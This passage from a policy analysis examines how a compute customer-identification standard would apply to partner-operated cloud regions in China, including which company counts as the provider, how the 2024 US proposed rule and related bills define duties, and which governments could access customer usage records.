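An exemption for small regions could work if it ended automatically once a region passed a set number of accelerators. The standard would then need to specify whether the licensed operator or the technology supplier must regularly disclose how many accelerators the region has.

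## Which company a common customer standard would bind

A compute customer standard would place duties on "providers" or "sellers" of computing power. In a partner-operated region, either word could mean the licensed operator, the technology supplier or both. The US government has proposed one definition, and members of Congress have written bills that mostly do not need one. Much of this wording would fail to cover Sinnet and 21Vianet or leave unclear which company has to act.

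### Four tests for a provider

Under a licence test, the provider is the company that holds the permit needed to sell the service. In China that permit is an IDC licence that includes cloud, so regulators could use their existing list of licence holders. The United States has no general licence for cloud companies, so no company there would count as a provider under the test.

Under a contract test, the standard would bind the company whose agreement gives the customer the right to use the service. Anyone with a copy of the agreement can apply the test. But companies write their own agreements, so a corporate group could have customers sign with whichever affiliate has the fewest duties.

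Under an operation test, the standard would bind the company that runs the machines and can start or stop a customer's access. This test most closely matches what happens in the data centre, but outsiders can't always tell which company is operating the service. If Microsoft's engineers install updates remotely, for example, Microsoft and 21Vianet share the work of running the machines.

Under a technology test, the standard would bind the company that controls the platform and could withhold it. This test needs a limit, because a cloud region also depends on Nvidia's chips and software from many other firms. One sensible limit is to count only the platform that assigns machines to accounts and meters their use.

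| Case | Holds the licence | Contracts with the customer | Operates the machines | Controls the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Beijing | Sinnet | Sinnet | Sinnet | Amazon |
| AWS Singapore | No Chinese licence needed | An Amazon company | An Amazon company, perhaps a different one | Amazon |
| Azure in China, bought through an intermediary | A 21Vianet company | 21Vianet, with a second agreement between customer and intermediary | 21Vianet | Microsoft |
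| Hypothetical Amazon-owned company in a pilot area | That company | That company | That company | Amazon |

In the two existing Chinese cases, only the technology test leads to an American company.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The most detailed official attempt at a definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on cloud customers. It covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run software of their choice. Providers would have to identify their foreign customers, including anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. They would also have to report, normally within 15 days, foreign customers who trained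 certain large AI models.

The proposal defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers such a product. This includes companies formed under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The product must also either be owned by a United States person or operate on US territory.

Sinnet is not a United States person. Amazon's Beijing subsidiary is not a provider either, because BIS said that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider does not count as one. Companies commenting on an earlier notice had asked for this exclusion, arguing that covering subsidiaries would go beyond the presidential order behind the rule. Amazon's American parent would therefore be the only possible provider in Beijing, and only if it "offers" the service there. That is hard to argue, because only Sinnet promises to provide the service in its customer agreement.

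The proposal could also reach a foreign seller as a reseller. An American provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller of its products had a written programme for identifying customers. This duty would apply to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" such resale, and "enable" fairly describes what Amazon does for Sinnet.

A foreign reseller sets up an account to obtain cloud products and pass them on to others. Sinnet doesn't appear to buy machine time from Amazon. It pays for technology and support, and runs the region itself. BIS could reply that Sinnet resells the AWS service itself. Section 6.3 of the Sinnet agreement would give this argument some support, because it lists Sinnet, Amazon's companies and their affiliates and licensors as owners of the service and its technology without saying who owns which part. Amazon would probably still have the better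 argument, since a technology licence is not an account that anyone can use to start a machine.

The exclusion of subsidiaries could matter in Singapore too. If Amazon's American parent signed the agreement there, it would probably count as a provider. A Singapore subsidiary that signed would not count, although the parent might have to treat it as a foreign reseller. Two customers renting the same machines could then be subject to different duties depending on which Amazon company signed their contracts.

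In one of the rule's worked examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. The American company has to report the training, but the example places no such duty on the building's owner. A common standard could treat building owners the same way, so no one would have to find out who owns the data centres in Beijing.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation" since the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reseller and AI-reporting provisions,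 but the basic customer checks rest on a separate order from 2021.

### Remote-access bills and a draft treaty

The Remote Access Security Act would extend American export controls to people who use controlled technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). At that time, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat the sale of cloud services as an export. The bill would let the bureau regulate and license remote access and impose penalties.

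The House version defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, according to a summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks bills. The definition depends on the item and the user, so it would cover remote use of a controlled American chip in a partner-operated Beijing region whether Sinnet or Amazon sold time on it. It leaves BIS to decide whether the operator, the supplier or the customer has to apply for a licence.

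The Senate version is narrower, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It covers items on the Commerce Department's control list and users from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It applies only to infrastructure as a service. IAPS warns that a customer could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company sets up the machines. A compute customer standard limited to infrastructure as a service would have the same gap, because a developer could avoid the checks by buying the more convenient managed platform.

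The Senate had not passed the remote-access bill by mid-November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and China to the annual defence legislation, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A separate bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A vague definition does less harm when reporting is voluntary, because nobody breaks the law by failing to report.

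The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty would require governments to find large clusters of AI chips on their territory and keep them monitored. This approach is closest to the operation test, and it does not depend on whether Sinnet or Amazon sells the service. But some company would still have to let the inspectors in, and each country's law would have to specify which one.

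### The case for binding the licensed operator

China's 2017 licensing measures already require operators to check their customers' identities. The following argument for using the same company in an international standard is a constructed one:

1. The company that accepts a customer is best placed to ask who the customer is, and to refuse it.
2. In a partner-operated region this is the licensed operator, which signs the customer, collects its documents and can suspend its account.
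3. A duty needs a government that can punish a breach, and China can fine the licensed operator or revoke its licence.
4. The standard should therefore bind the licensed operator.

The claim that the operator knows who its customers are is stronger than the claim that it knows how they use the service. Sinnet bills its customers monthly, so it must have figures for each account. But Amazon's companies maintain the platform that presumably produces those figures. If Sinnet received only billing totals, it might not notice that a customer was running 1,000 accelerators as a single cluster. A legal duty would give Sinnet a reason to ask Amazon for more detailed records, and Amazon would have little reason to refuse.

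American officials would probably worry more about enforcement. China can punish Sinnet, but it might not want to if the customer were a Chinese developer the government favoured. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Those three have nearly two-thirds of the mainland market, and no American company supplies their cloud platforms. If Washington can't rely on Chinese enforcement, binding Amazon in Beijing would fix only a small part of the problem.

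Others oppose customer checks for any cloud company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told the Commerce Department that such checks were costly, burdensome for small firms and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. The rules it was commenting on were aimed mainly at hackers, who can abandon one cheap account and quickly open another. A developer that needs 1,000 accelerators for three months can't switch accounts so easily. In China, operators already check identities, so the main extra cost would be tracing customers' ultimate owners.

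Even within China, holding the licence is not a good way to define which company the standard binds. Blue Cloud's parent may hold the licence for Azure while Blue Cloud signs the contracts with customers, in which case a licence test would bind a company that has no agreements with them. The case for binding Sinnet rests on its contracts and its operation of the region, with the licence as a means of enforcement.

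### The case for binding the technology supplier

Supporters of the remote-access bills want American law to follow American technology. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement, argues that foreign adversaries should not be able to reach through the cloud the chips they are barred from acquiring. The bill's Senate sponsors make much the same case in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). They do not say there that Amazon should check Sinnet's customers. Someone who wanted a common standard to require that could argue as follows:

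1. The licensed operator can't sell the service without the supplier's platform.
2. The supplier can therefore demand proper customer checks and withhold its technology if the operator fails to make them.
3. The supplier's home government can enforce a duty on the supplier, whatever the operator's government does.
4. The standard should therefore bind the technology supplier.

Washington, as the home government, can both loosen and tighten the terms on which American technology reaches China within a single year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November, the agency tightened the rules on remote access.

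Nvidia, a chip supplier, has also set a condition for its buyers. It said in November 2026 that it would stop selling AI chips to those that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit. It had warned buyers that the remote-access bill could expose both sides to legal action.

But Nvidia's condition concerns the overall mix of a buyer's customers, so Nvidia can apply it without identifying each customer or keeping records of what they do. Amazon could similarly require Sinnet to check its customers even if Amazon could not check them itself. A supplier's power over the operator is therefore not enough to justify a duty that requires the supplier to know the customers.

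The standard could close that gap by requiring Sinnet to share its customer records with Amazon. Both companies would then hold the same records, and Chinese law might forbid sending those records abroad. Amazon would also have to decide whether to trust Sinnet's checks or repeat them, probably with staff who had never dealt with the customer.

China would have an objection in principle, because Washington would be ordering an American company to vet the people who rent machines in Beijing. The rule would be reciprocal on paper, which a supporter could cite in its defense, but Washington would hardly let a Chinese software supplier vet an American cloud company's customers.

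The supplier could also respond by leaving. Microsoft gets only a small share of its revenue from China and has already considered withdrawing, and a costly duty to check 21Vianet's customers might lead it to do so. 21Vianet would then need another platform, quite possibly a Chinese one, and Washington would have less influence over the region. The supplier's power therefore justifies giving it some role in customer checks, but the case for making it the main company responsible for them is poor.

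### Law for the operator, contract for the supplier

A third approach would divide the work:

1. The licensed operator deals with the customers, so the law should require it to make the checks.
2. The technology supplier can put pressure on an operator whose regulator misses or ignores its failures.
3. A contract can commit the operator to terms that the supplier's home government can't impose on it directly.
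4. Chinese law should therefore bind the operator, and American law should require the supplier to make compliance a condition of its technology licence.

This argument is also constructed, but its second half closely follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal for foreign resellers. The American provider would have to require each reseller to run an identification programme, and would have to give the Commerce Department a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If the provider had evidence that a reseller was failing to comply, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

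Amazon and Sinnet would not duplicate each other's work under such a system if Amazon reviewed Sinnet's procedures and Sinnet handled the individual customers. The 2024 proposal did not fully separate these roles, because foreign resellers would also have reported large training runs to the American provider, which would have passed the reports to the US government. A common standard could drop that step and have each operator report to its own authorities.

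Amazon might supervise leniently because it earns fees from the region. The 2024 proposal partly addresses this by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that officials can infer from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts, so Amazon could not protect itself simply by never asking how Sinnet checks its customers. However, it would be harder to prove what Amazon had chosen not to find out in Ningxia.

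Ending the relationship after 30 days would be far too broad a penalty for a partner-operated region. A foreign reseller may be one of many sellers, but Sinnet's whole AWS business depends on Amazon's platform. Cutting Sinnet off would punish every company with a website in the region because of a few badly checked accounts. Amazon could instead refuse to support new accelerators until Sinnet fixed the problem, which would affect the customers the standard is about and leave most others unaffected.

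The biggest difficulty is that the contract would cause the least trouble when it was least needed, because if China adopted and enforced the standard, Amazon's condition would only repeat Chinese law. If China did not adopt the standard, the condition would in effect be an American export policy, and Chinese authorities might tell Sinnet to ignore it. The contract would be most useful if China adopted the standard but enforced it unevenly.

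Dividing the work this way is still the most practical of the three approaches. Most of the standard's effect would come from the operator's legal duty, which could apply on its own if the two governments failed to agree on the supplier's part.

### How banks treat companies they do not own

Banks face a similar question about their responsibility for business abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose members include the United States and China, sets standards against money laundering. Under these standards, a banking group should apply its customer checks in foreign branches and majority-owned subsidiaries. If the host country's rules are weaker, the group should follow its home country's rules as far as local law allows. If local law prevents the group from fully doing so, it has to take other precautions and inform its home supervisor.

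A parent bank can do this because it controls the subsidiary. It can appoint the managers, pay for more compliance staff and order an audit. Amazon would have the same powers over a company it owned in a pilot area, but its technology contract with Sinnet does not give it a shareholder's control. The bank rule is therefore a good model for a foreign-owned licence holder but not for the existing partnerships. The 2024 American proposal would not have followed the bank rule even for wholly owned subsidiaries, which it excluded from its definition of a provider.

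A better comparison for Sinnet is correspondent banking, in which one bank provides an account to a foreign bank so that the foreign bank's customers can make payments abroad. The bank providing the account usually doesn't own the foreign bank. FATF expects the providing bank to learn about the foreign bank's business and assess its controls, but does not expect it to check each of the foreign bank's customers. Amazon would have much the same role if it reviewed Sinnet's procedures.

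The comparison has limits. A correspondent bank can notice strange payments because they pass through its own books, but Amazon may see very little of what happens in Beijing. Correspondent banks have also often responded to these duties by dropping foreign banks in countries they consider risky. Microsoft might similarly drop 21Vianet if it were held responsible for too much.

### Applying the tests

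Under a contract test, one seller would be responsible for each rental, so Sinnet would check the hypothetical Chinese AI company when it rents in Beijing, and an Amazon company would check it when it rents in Singapore.

Neither Sinnet nor Amazon knows how much computing a customer rents from the two of them combined. A three-month rental of 1,000 A100 chips from either company would fall just short of a reporting threshold of 10^24 operations. A developer could begin training a model on Sinnet's chips in Beijing, then move the partly trained model to Singapore and finish it on Amazon's. The whole run would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, and neither company would have to report it.

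Binding Amazon in both places would help only if Amazon could see the Beijing records. Neither that nor a better definition of the provider would address a developer that moved from Alibaba to AWS. For that, the authorities would need a way to match customers across sellers, perhaps by the registration number of the ultimate parent, and an agreement to compare large rentals.

A German carmaker might have a global AWS account and a Chinese subsidiary with a Sinnet account. Amazon checks the parent and Sinnet checks the subsidiary. Both ask who ultimately owns the customer, so the carmaker sends similar papers twice, but each provider is still checking its own customer. Under a technology test, Amazon would also have to check the subsidiary, and Chinese law would still require Sinnet to do so.

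The 2024 wording has another flaw. Amazon could skip most of the checks on an American carmaker's account if the carmaker and all its beneficial owners were United States persons, while the carmaker's Chinese subsidiary would count as foreign. Each country might want to exempt its own companies in this way, but a common standard with such exemptions would leave each government's favourite developers unchecked at home. The duties should apply whatever the customer's nationality.

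An Azure customer that buys through an intermediary has agreements with both 21Vianet and the intermediary. If "provider" meant any company that sells the service, both would have to check the customer, and each might assume the other had done it. 21Vianet should be responsible because its agreement gives the customer access to the machines. The intermediary could collect the documents on 21Vianet's behalf. FATF similarly allows banks to rely on others for some checks, but the bank remains responsible if the checks are poor.

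An intermediary can also open the Azure account in its own name, as AppInChina offers to do, so that the client's only agreement is with AppInChina. Nobody would then have to identify the client unless the standard counted resellers as providers. If it did, 21Vianet would check AppInChina and AppInChina would check the client, so each customer would be checked once.

A company that Amazon wholly owned in Beijing would be the provider under Chinese law, whether the test was licence, contract or operation. The 2024 American wording would exclude it as a foreign subsidiary, which would do no harm if China had adopted the same duties. A bank-style rule would also make the American parent responsible for it. The company might then have to satisfy two regulators and, worse, report the same training run to two governments. The standard could avoid this by making the country where the machines are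 the main supervisor. The parent would still have to ensure that its subsidiary had proper procedures.

### A one-sentence definition

A definition based on American nationality would miss companies in Beijing, and one based on holding a telecom licence would miss companies in the United States. Wording that covered everyone who "offers or enables" cloud services would be too broad, since it could bind Sinnet, Amazon and perhaps Nvidia for one rental, and an Azure intermediary for another. A test based only on who operates the machines would miss resellers such as AppInChina, which run none.

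The contract test has the fewest problems, provided that it covers resellers and managed platforms. A standard could use this sentence:

*A provider is the company, wherever it is based and whoever owns it, whose agreement with a customer lets that customer run software or train AI models on machines reached over a network, whether the company operates those machines or resells access to them.*

Under this definition, Sinnet is the provider in Beijing and the Amazon company that signs the agreement is the provider in Singapore. 21Vianet is the provider for a customer that buys Azure through an intermediary but has its own agreement with 21Vianet. Licensing its platform to Sinnet does not make Amazon a provider, because the licence gives no customer the right to use the machines. A separate clause could require technology suppliers to make compliance a condition of their licences. Customers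 who only send questions to a finished model through someone else's service are deliberately excluded, a choice that some governments might dispute.

A group could still abuse the definition by having its customers sign with a small company with no engineers or records. Chinese licensing law makes this difficult in Beijing, because the company selling the service needs its own licence and can't borrow one. Other countries have no such barrier. The standard should therefore require every provider to have the right to obtain usage records from whoever runs the machines and the power to have a customer cut off. A company that couldn't show both would be in breach from the day it signed its first customer.

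## Who would see the customer records

If a standard binds Sinnet or 21Vianet, the customer records stay with a Chinese company, on machines in China. Chinese authorities could get them fairly easily. It is harder to say whether Amazon, Microsoft or the American government could, partly because a company can "have" a record in several ways.

### Four kinds of access

A company holds a record if it runs the machines that store it, and can read the record if its staff can open and understand the file. Contracts and laws limit what the company may use the record for, but an authority may be able to compel the company to hand it over even if the contract forbids it.

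If an AI company encrypts its training data before storing it in Beijing and keeps the key to itself, Sinnet holds the data but can't read it. Training usually requires decrypted data, so someone with deep enough access to the running machines might still see it, but Sinnet's contract forbids it from looking at customer data in most circumstances. A Chinese authority could order Sinnet to hand over what it has, which might be only the encrypted files.

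Encryption gives customers much less protection for account information, identity documents and usage records. The operator has to read a business licence to check it, and has to know how long the machines ran before it can send a bill. The main uncertainties are who else gets a copy of these records, what they may do with it and who can demand it.

### What the AWS operators collect

Under Sinnet's privacy policy (2024), a company opening an account in the Beijing region gives Sinnet its contacts' names, addresses and phone numbers, and the type and number of an identity document for its network security staff. Once the company starts buying services, Sinnet also processes the company's bank or card details and its history of purchases, usage, bills and payments.

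Sinnet may also log customers' internet addresses and their API calls, which are the commands that software sends to the platform, for example to start a machine. For the hypothetical Chinese AI company that rents 1,000 accelerators for three months, these logs could show when each batch of machines started and stopped, and where the commands came from. If the company had secretly resold the time to another developer, the addresses might be the first sign of it.

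When a customer changes its account information, Sinnet usually keeps the earlier version. An investigator could use the old versions to check whether a company had changed its name or contacts shortly before a large rental. But Sinnet does not commit to a fixed retention period. It keeps personal information for as long as its stated purposes or the law require, whereas the 2024 American proposal would have required retention for at least two years after an account closed.

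### What clause 1.4 covers

Sinnet and NWCD, which calls itself Western Cloud Data, both promise in clause 1.4 of their customer agreements to store customer content only in China. They also promise to access or use it only as needed to maintain or provide the service, to comply with the law and Chinese compliance procedures, or to answer requests from authorities.

The operators also promise not to give content to any government or third party, or move it out of their Chinese network, unless this is necessary to comply with the law, those procedures or an authority's request. The wording does not limit "governmental or regulatory authorities" to Chinese ones, although Chinese law restricts what an operator can give a foreign authority. The operators will tell the customer about a legal order unless doing so would break the law or go against an authority's request.

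Account information gets less protection. Under the same clause, the operator of the other Chinese region "will have access" to it, and the customer consents in advance. NWCD could therefore see the AI company's account information even if the company never rented a machine in Ningxia. NWCD's own privacy policy would govern what it did with the information.

Identity documents probably count as account information too, since customers supply them to open an account, but the agreement does not list them among its examples.

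Usage records fit neither category well. The platform produces them, so the customer does not "provide" them, and they are neither files the customer stored nor results it computed. Clause 1.4 therefore seems to leave out the records that a compute customer standard would need most.

The confidentiality clause does not fill this gap. Section 11.9 requires the customer to keep the secrets of Sinnet, Amazon's companies and their partners, but it does not require Sinnet to keep the customer's secrets. Chinese trade-secret law might protect an AI company that does not want competitors to know how much computing it uses, but the company's contract with Sinnet gives it little protection.

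### What Amazon may receive

Under section 3.1 of its privacy policy, Sinnet may share personal information with Amazon's companies and other business partners for technical and customer support. They may receive only the information they need for that work and "may not use it for other purposes". Western Cloud Data (2024) has the same terms for Ningxia.

If the AI company reported a fault in its accelerators, an Amazon engineer could receive the contact person's name and the details of the problem. Permission to use the name for support would not cover checking it against an American sanctions list.

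Section 3.2 is broader. It lets the operator share account and other personal information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law, enforce its agreements or protect the rights, property or security of others, including the "Technology Providers" (presumably Amazon's companies). Amazon could argue that a customer who evaded American export rules put Amazon's rights at risk, so Sinnet could tell Amazon who the customer was. The wording would let Sinnet agree but does not oblige it to share anything.

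All these limits apply to personal information, and much of a company's file may not be personal information. The FAQ in Microsoft's China playbook quotes the definition in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which covers recorded information about identified or identifiable natural persons. A record that a company ran 1,000 accelerators from March to May identifies no natural person. However, Sinnet lists usage and billing history among the information it processes under the policy, so it may apply the same limits to the whole file. Even so, a corporate customer would have trouble proving that the policy forbade Amazon to use records of the customer's accelerator-hours for some other purpose.

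The operating agreement between Sinnet and Amazon may specify who can see the customer records. If it doesn't, the contact person's phone number is better protected against access by Amazon than the company's usage records are.

Sinnet employs outside firms to deliver hardware, process payments and assess credit and compliance risks, among other jobs. These firms might also hold part of a customer's file, but each is allowed to use personal information only for its own task.

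### What Microsoft can see

The contract terms for Azure are harder to compare because, according to 21Vianet's *Legal Information* (2023), customers get the premium agreement from their sales contact. The premium agreement incorporates the same general service terms as the standard one, and a separate privacy statement covers personal information.

Microsoft's statement that it has no access to customer data in 21Vianet's regions mainly covers customer content. Microsoft does not say in its playbook whether it can see account information, identity documents or usage records.

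21Vianet's systems produce detailed usage records. Customers with a premium agreement can see their past usage in an online portal, with a delay of up to five days, download monthly reports, and connect their own software to the portal to collect the figures. Microsoft built the technology, but it could supply the software for such a portal without receiving the figures.

Support is a more likely way for customer records to reach Microsoft. Customers with enterprise support file tickets through a website called Services Hub, where they have to pick product names beginning with "21Vianet", which suggests that the site also handles Microsoft's other products. If so, a ticket would put the customer's name, contact person and a description of the problem into a system that Microsoft can read. On its page about Azure's Chinese data centres, Microsoft also mentions ways to export or delete personal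 data that customers submit for support, so some of this data evidently stays on file after the ticket closes.

Some sellers' accounts for Azure in China also run through Microsoft's own website. Under 21Vianet's *Azure China Marketplace Publisher Agreement*, software companies that sell through the Azure store in China manage their accounts in Partner Center, a portal at a Microsoft web address. This is weak evidence about the AI company's records, because these companies sell software and don't necessarily rent machines.

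If a customer buys Azure through an intermediary, an inspector would need both 21Vianet's usage records and the intermediary's invoices to compare the customer's hours of use with its payments.

### What Chinese authorities can require

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires companies that run networks to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. They must also give technical support and assistance to the police and state security agencies when those agencies protect national security or investigate crimes. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 kept these duties and raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan.

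The six-month rule does not guarantee that Sinnet could reconstruct a training run a year later, because a log of network activity may not record all usage. Sinnet would probably keep its bills longer, but they contain less detail.

Under article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, police and state security agencies that complete an approval procedure can collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and companies must cooperate. Sinnet's privacy policy allows it to collect or use information directly related to national security or a criminal investigation without the person's consent, and to share personal information when authorities ask for it.

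The operator also enforces some police requirements. Microsoft warns that Azure customers in China who launch a website must complete a filing with the local police within 30 days. If they don't, 21Vianet can suspend their access.

MIIT has more routine ways to get information. Since a 2012 notice, it has required companies seeking an IDC licence to build management systems that connect to the regulators' systems. These cover the operator's machine rooms, its internet addresses and the customers that use them. Regulators can use them to trace a website and order the operator to deal with illegal content. Operators can also use them to report customer information automatically, without a police officer asking for each file.

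MIIT designed these systems for websites and network security, so they probably don't record accelerator-hours. The ministry could probably require that figure without a new law, because it can attach special conditions to licences. A compute customer standard would therefore make it easier for the Chinese state to see large AI customers, but would give it little new legal power. The AI company in Beijing would face a bigger change if its records went to another government.

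### Chinese limits on answering foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies any data stored in the country, including a company's usage records, without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information, such as the ID number of the AI company's network security officer.

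A company that breaks article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious, and may lose its business licences. For Sinnet, losing its IDC licence would be much worse than the fine. If an American prosecutor wrote to Sinnet directly, it would be sensible for Sinnet to refer the prosecutor to the Chinese government, even if it wanted to help.

Both articles allow Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties and other international agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A compute customer standard could therefore provide for exchanges between governments without breaking either law.

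It is less clear whether the articles would apply to an ordinary report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. BIS has enforcement officers, so Chinese authorities would probably count it as a law-enforcement body. They might treat a purely technical joint body differently. An operator would want written approval before reporting to either one.

Different rules apply to giving records to a foreign company. If Sinnet sends an Amazon engineer in Seattle the details of a support ticket, it is transferring data abroad but not yet answering a foreign authority. According to the January 2023 FAQ in Microsoft's playbook, a company had to pass a government security assessment before sending personal information abroad above certain volumes. China relaxed these thresholds in March 2024, and a few contact names would fall far below them.

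"Important data" needs an assessment at any volume. A draft regulation quoted in the playbook defined it as data that could endanger national security or public interests if leaked, tampered with or illegally obtained. One accelerator bill probably doesn't qualify, but a list of the largest AI computing customers in China, with their monthly usage, might well. A foreign government would find that list far more useful than any single bill.

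### Whether an American order would reach the records

Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court. The Act requires a cloud or communications provider to obey a valid American order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country.

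The Act relies on an older law, the Stored Communications Act, which sets different legal requirements for different records. Investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as the customer's name, length of service and payment method. They generally need a court order for more detailed usage records, and normally need a warrant for content. All three are meant for investigating particular cases, mostly criminal ones, so the US government could not use them to collect routine quarterly reports from Amazon.

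Under fairly settled law, a record is not protected from an American order just because it is stored abroad or because a foreign law forbids disclosing it. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records kept in China. Prosecutors wanted the records for an investigation into North Korea's evasion of sanctions. The banks argued that the request should have gone through the Chinese government. The court had power over all three because they had branches in the United States or accounts at American banks.

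VNET, the parent of Azure's operator, is listed on Nasdaq, which gives American authorities some power over it. A court probably would not extend that power to a Chinese subsidiary's customer files in an unrelated case. No such American connection appears in the published accounts of Sinnet's AWS business, and Sinnet would probably ignore an American order sent to it directly.

An order to Amazon is more realistic. It would reach records in Amazon's control, but the CLOUD Act does not define "control". American courts have interpreted the term mostly in disputes over documents in civil cases, and they disagree on what it means.

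Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in Washington State. The federal appeals court for Washington and other western states decides whether a company must produce documents held by another firm by asking whether the company has a legal right to obtain them. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), it refused to make the American firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network produce documents held by the network's Swiss firm. The two firms shared a name and worked together, but the American firm had no legal right to the Swiss firm's files. Amazon and Sinnet have a similar relationship, except that Sinnet also depends on Amazon's software.

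Some other federal courts, particularly in New York, ask whether the company has the practical ability to get the document. Amazon might meet that test if one of its engineers could log in and download Sinnet's usage records. Prosecutors can sometimes choose the court, so Amazon could not be sure that the narrower test would apply.

Applying these tests to Amazon is an inference, because no reported case appears to have dealt with a partner-operated region. The answer probably depends on where the record is:

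- If the record exists only on Sinnet's systems, and Amazon has neither a login nor a contractual right to it, an order to Amazon would probably fail under either test.
- If Amazon's Beijing subsidiary has a copy in a support ticket, the order would probably reach it. American courts usually treat the files of a wholly owned subsidiary as within its parent's control.
- If the operating agreement lets Amazon inspect Sinnet's usage records, for example to check the fees Sinnet owes, Amazon has a legal right to at least those records. An order could then require it to use that right.

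Amazon could also argue that the Stored Communications Act does not cover these records, because the Act concerns records about a provider's own customers and the AI company in Beijing is Sinnet's customer. Prosecutors could avoid this argument with an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which also depends on whether Amazon controls the records but not on whose customer the AI company is.

Even if an American order covered the records, Amazon could face a conflict with Chinese law. If the copy was still in China, Amazon's subsidiary would need Chinese approval to release it. An American court can consider that conflict, but it does not have to excuse Amazon. If the copy was already in Seattle, article 36 would not seem to apply, because it concerns data stored in China. Chinese authorities might still punish Sinnet for sending it there.

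The same reasoning applies to Microsoft and 21Vianet, though there is less evidence. Microsoft probably controls a ticket in Services Hub, but probably not a usage record that exists only in 21Vianet's billing system.

American authorities could obtain the records of the Singapore rental much more easily, because an Amazon company holds them itself and no Chinese operator is involved. If that company is the American parent or a wholly owned subsidiary, an American order would very likely cover the records. Singapore's law could complicate the disclosure, but articles 36 and 41 would not apply to records that were never in China.

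If American law required Amazon to review Sinnet's procedures, their contract could let Amazon see how the checks worked without giving it a right to individual files. A clause that let Amazon demand any customer's record would probably put those records within Amazon's control, and an American order could then require Amazon to hand them over. Chinese officials might forbid such a clause. Limiting Amazon to the procedures would give the American government less information, but China would be much more likely to accept it.

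### Three ways to report one rental

Suppose a standard requires sellers to report any customer that uses more than one million accelerator-hours in three months. The AI company's rentals in Beijing and Singapore each come to about 2.2 million, so both exceed the threshold. Suppose also that Sinnet reports the Beijing rental to MIIT and Amazon reports the Singapore rental to an American regulator.

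None of the designs below requires customer content. They differ in what happens to Sinnet's report after MIIT receives it.

| Design | Who sees the company's name | Who sees its Beijing usage | Who sees only a total | Who could check the Beijing figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to MIIT only | Sinnet and MIIT | Sinnet and MIIT | Nobody abroad receives even a total | MIIT |
| Exchange of selected reports | Sinnet and MIIT, plus the American regulator if MIIT sends the report | The same | Nobody, unless the regulators also exchange totals | MIIT; the American regulator can check mainly the company's identity |
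| Summaries to a joint body | Sinnet and MIIT | Sinnet and MIIT | The joint body and the governments it informs | MIIT, and the joint body if it may inspect samples |

**Reporting only to the Chinese regulator** is the easiest design to adopt, because MIIT already supervises Sinnet and no data would leave China. Sinnet would report the customer's name, registration number, ultimate owner and 2.2 million accelerator-hours.

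MIIT could check the report by inspecting Sinnet's meters and comparing the hours with the bills. At Azure's list price for a V100, for example, 2.2 million accelerator-hours would cost about 51 million yuan. That amount should also appear in the company's payments and in any tax invoices it requested. A large gap between the list-price cost and the payments would need an explanation, though big customers often get discounts.

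The American regulator would see the Singapore rental but not the Beijing one. If the company trained one model across both places, each government would know about only half of the run. The US government would also have to trust that MIIT was collecting accurate reports and acting on them. The standard would give US officials who doubted this no evidence to change their minds.

**Exchange of selected reports.** The two regulators could send each other only the reports on customers that rented on both sides. The AI company did, so MIIT would send its name and Beijing usage to the American regulator and receive the Singapore record in return. Both regulators would then see the whole run of 4.4 million accelerator-hours, which no other design here allows.

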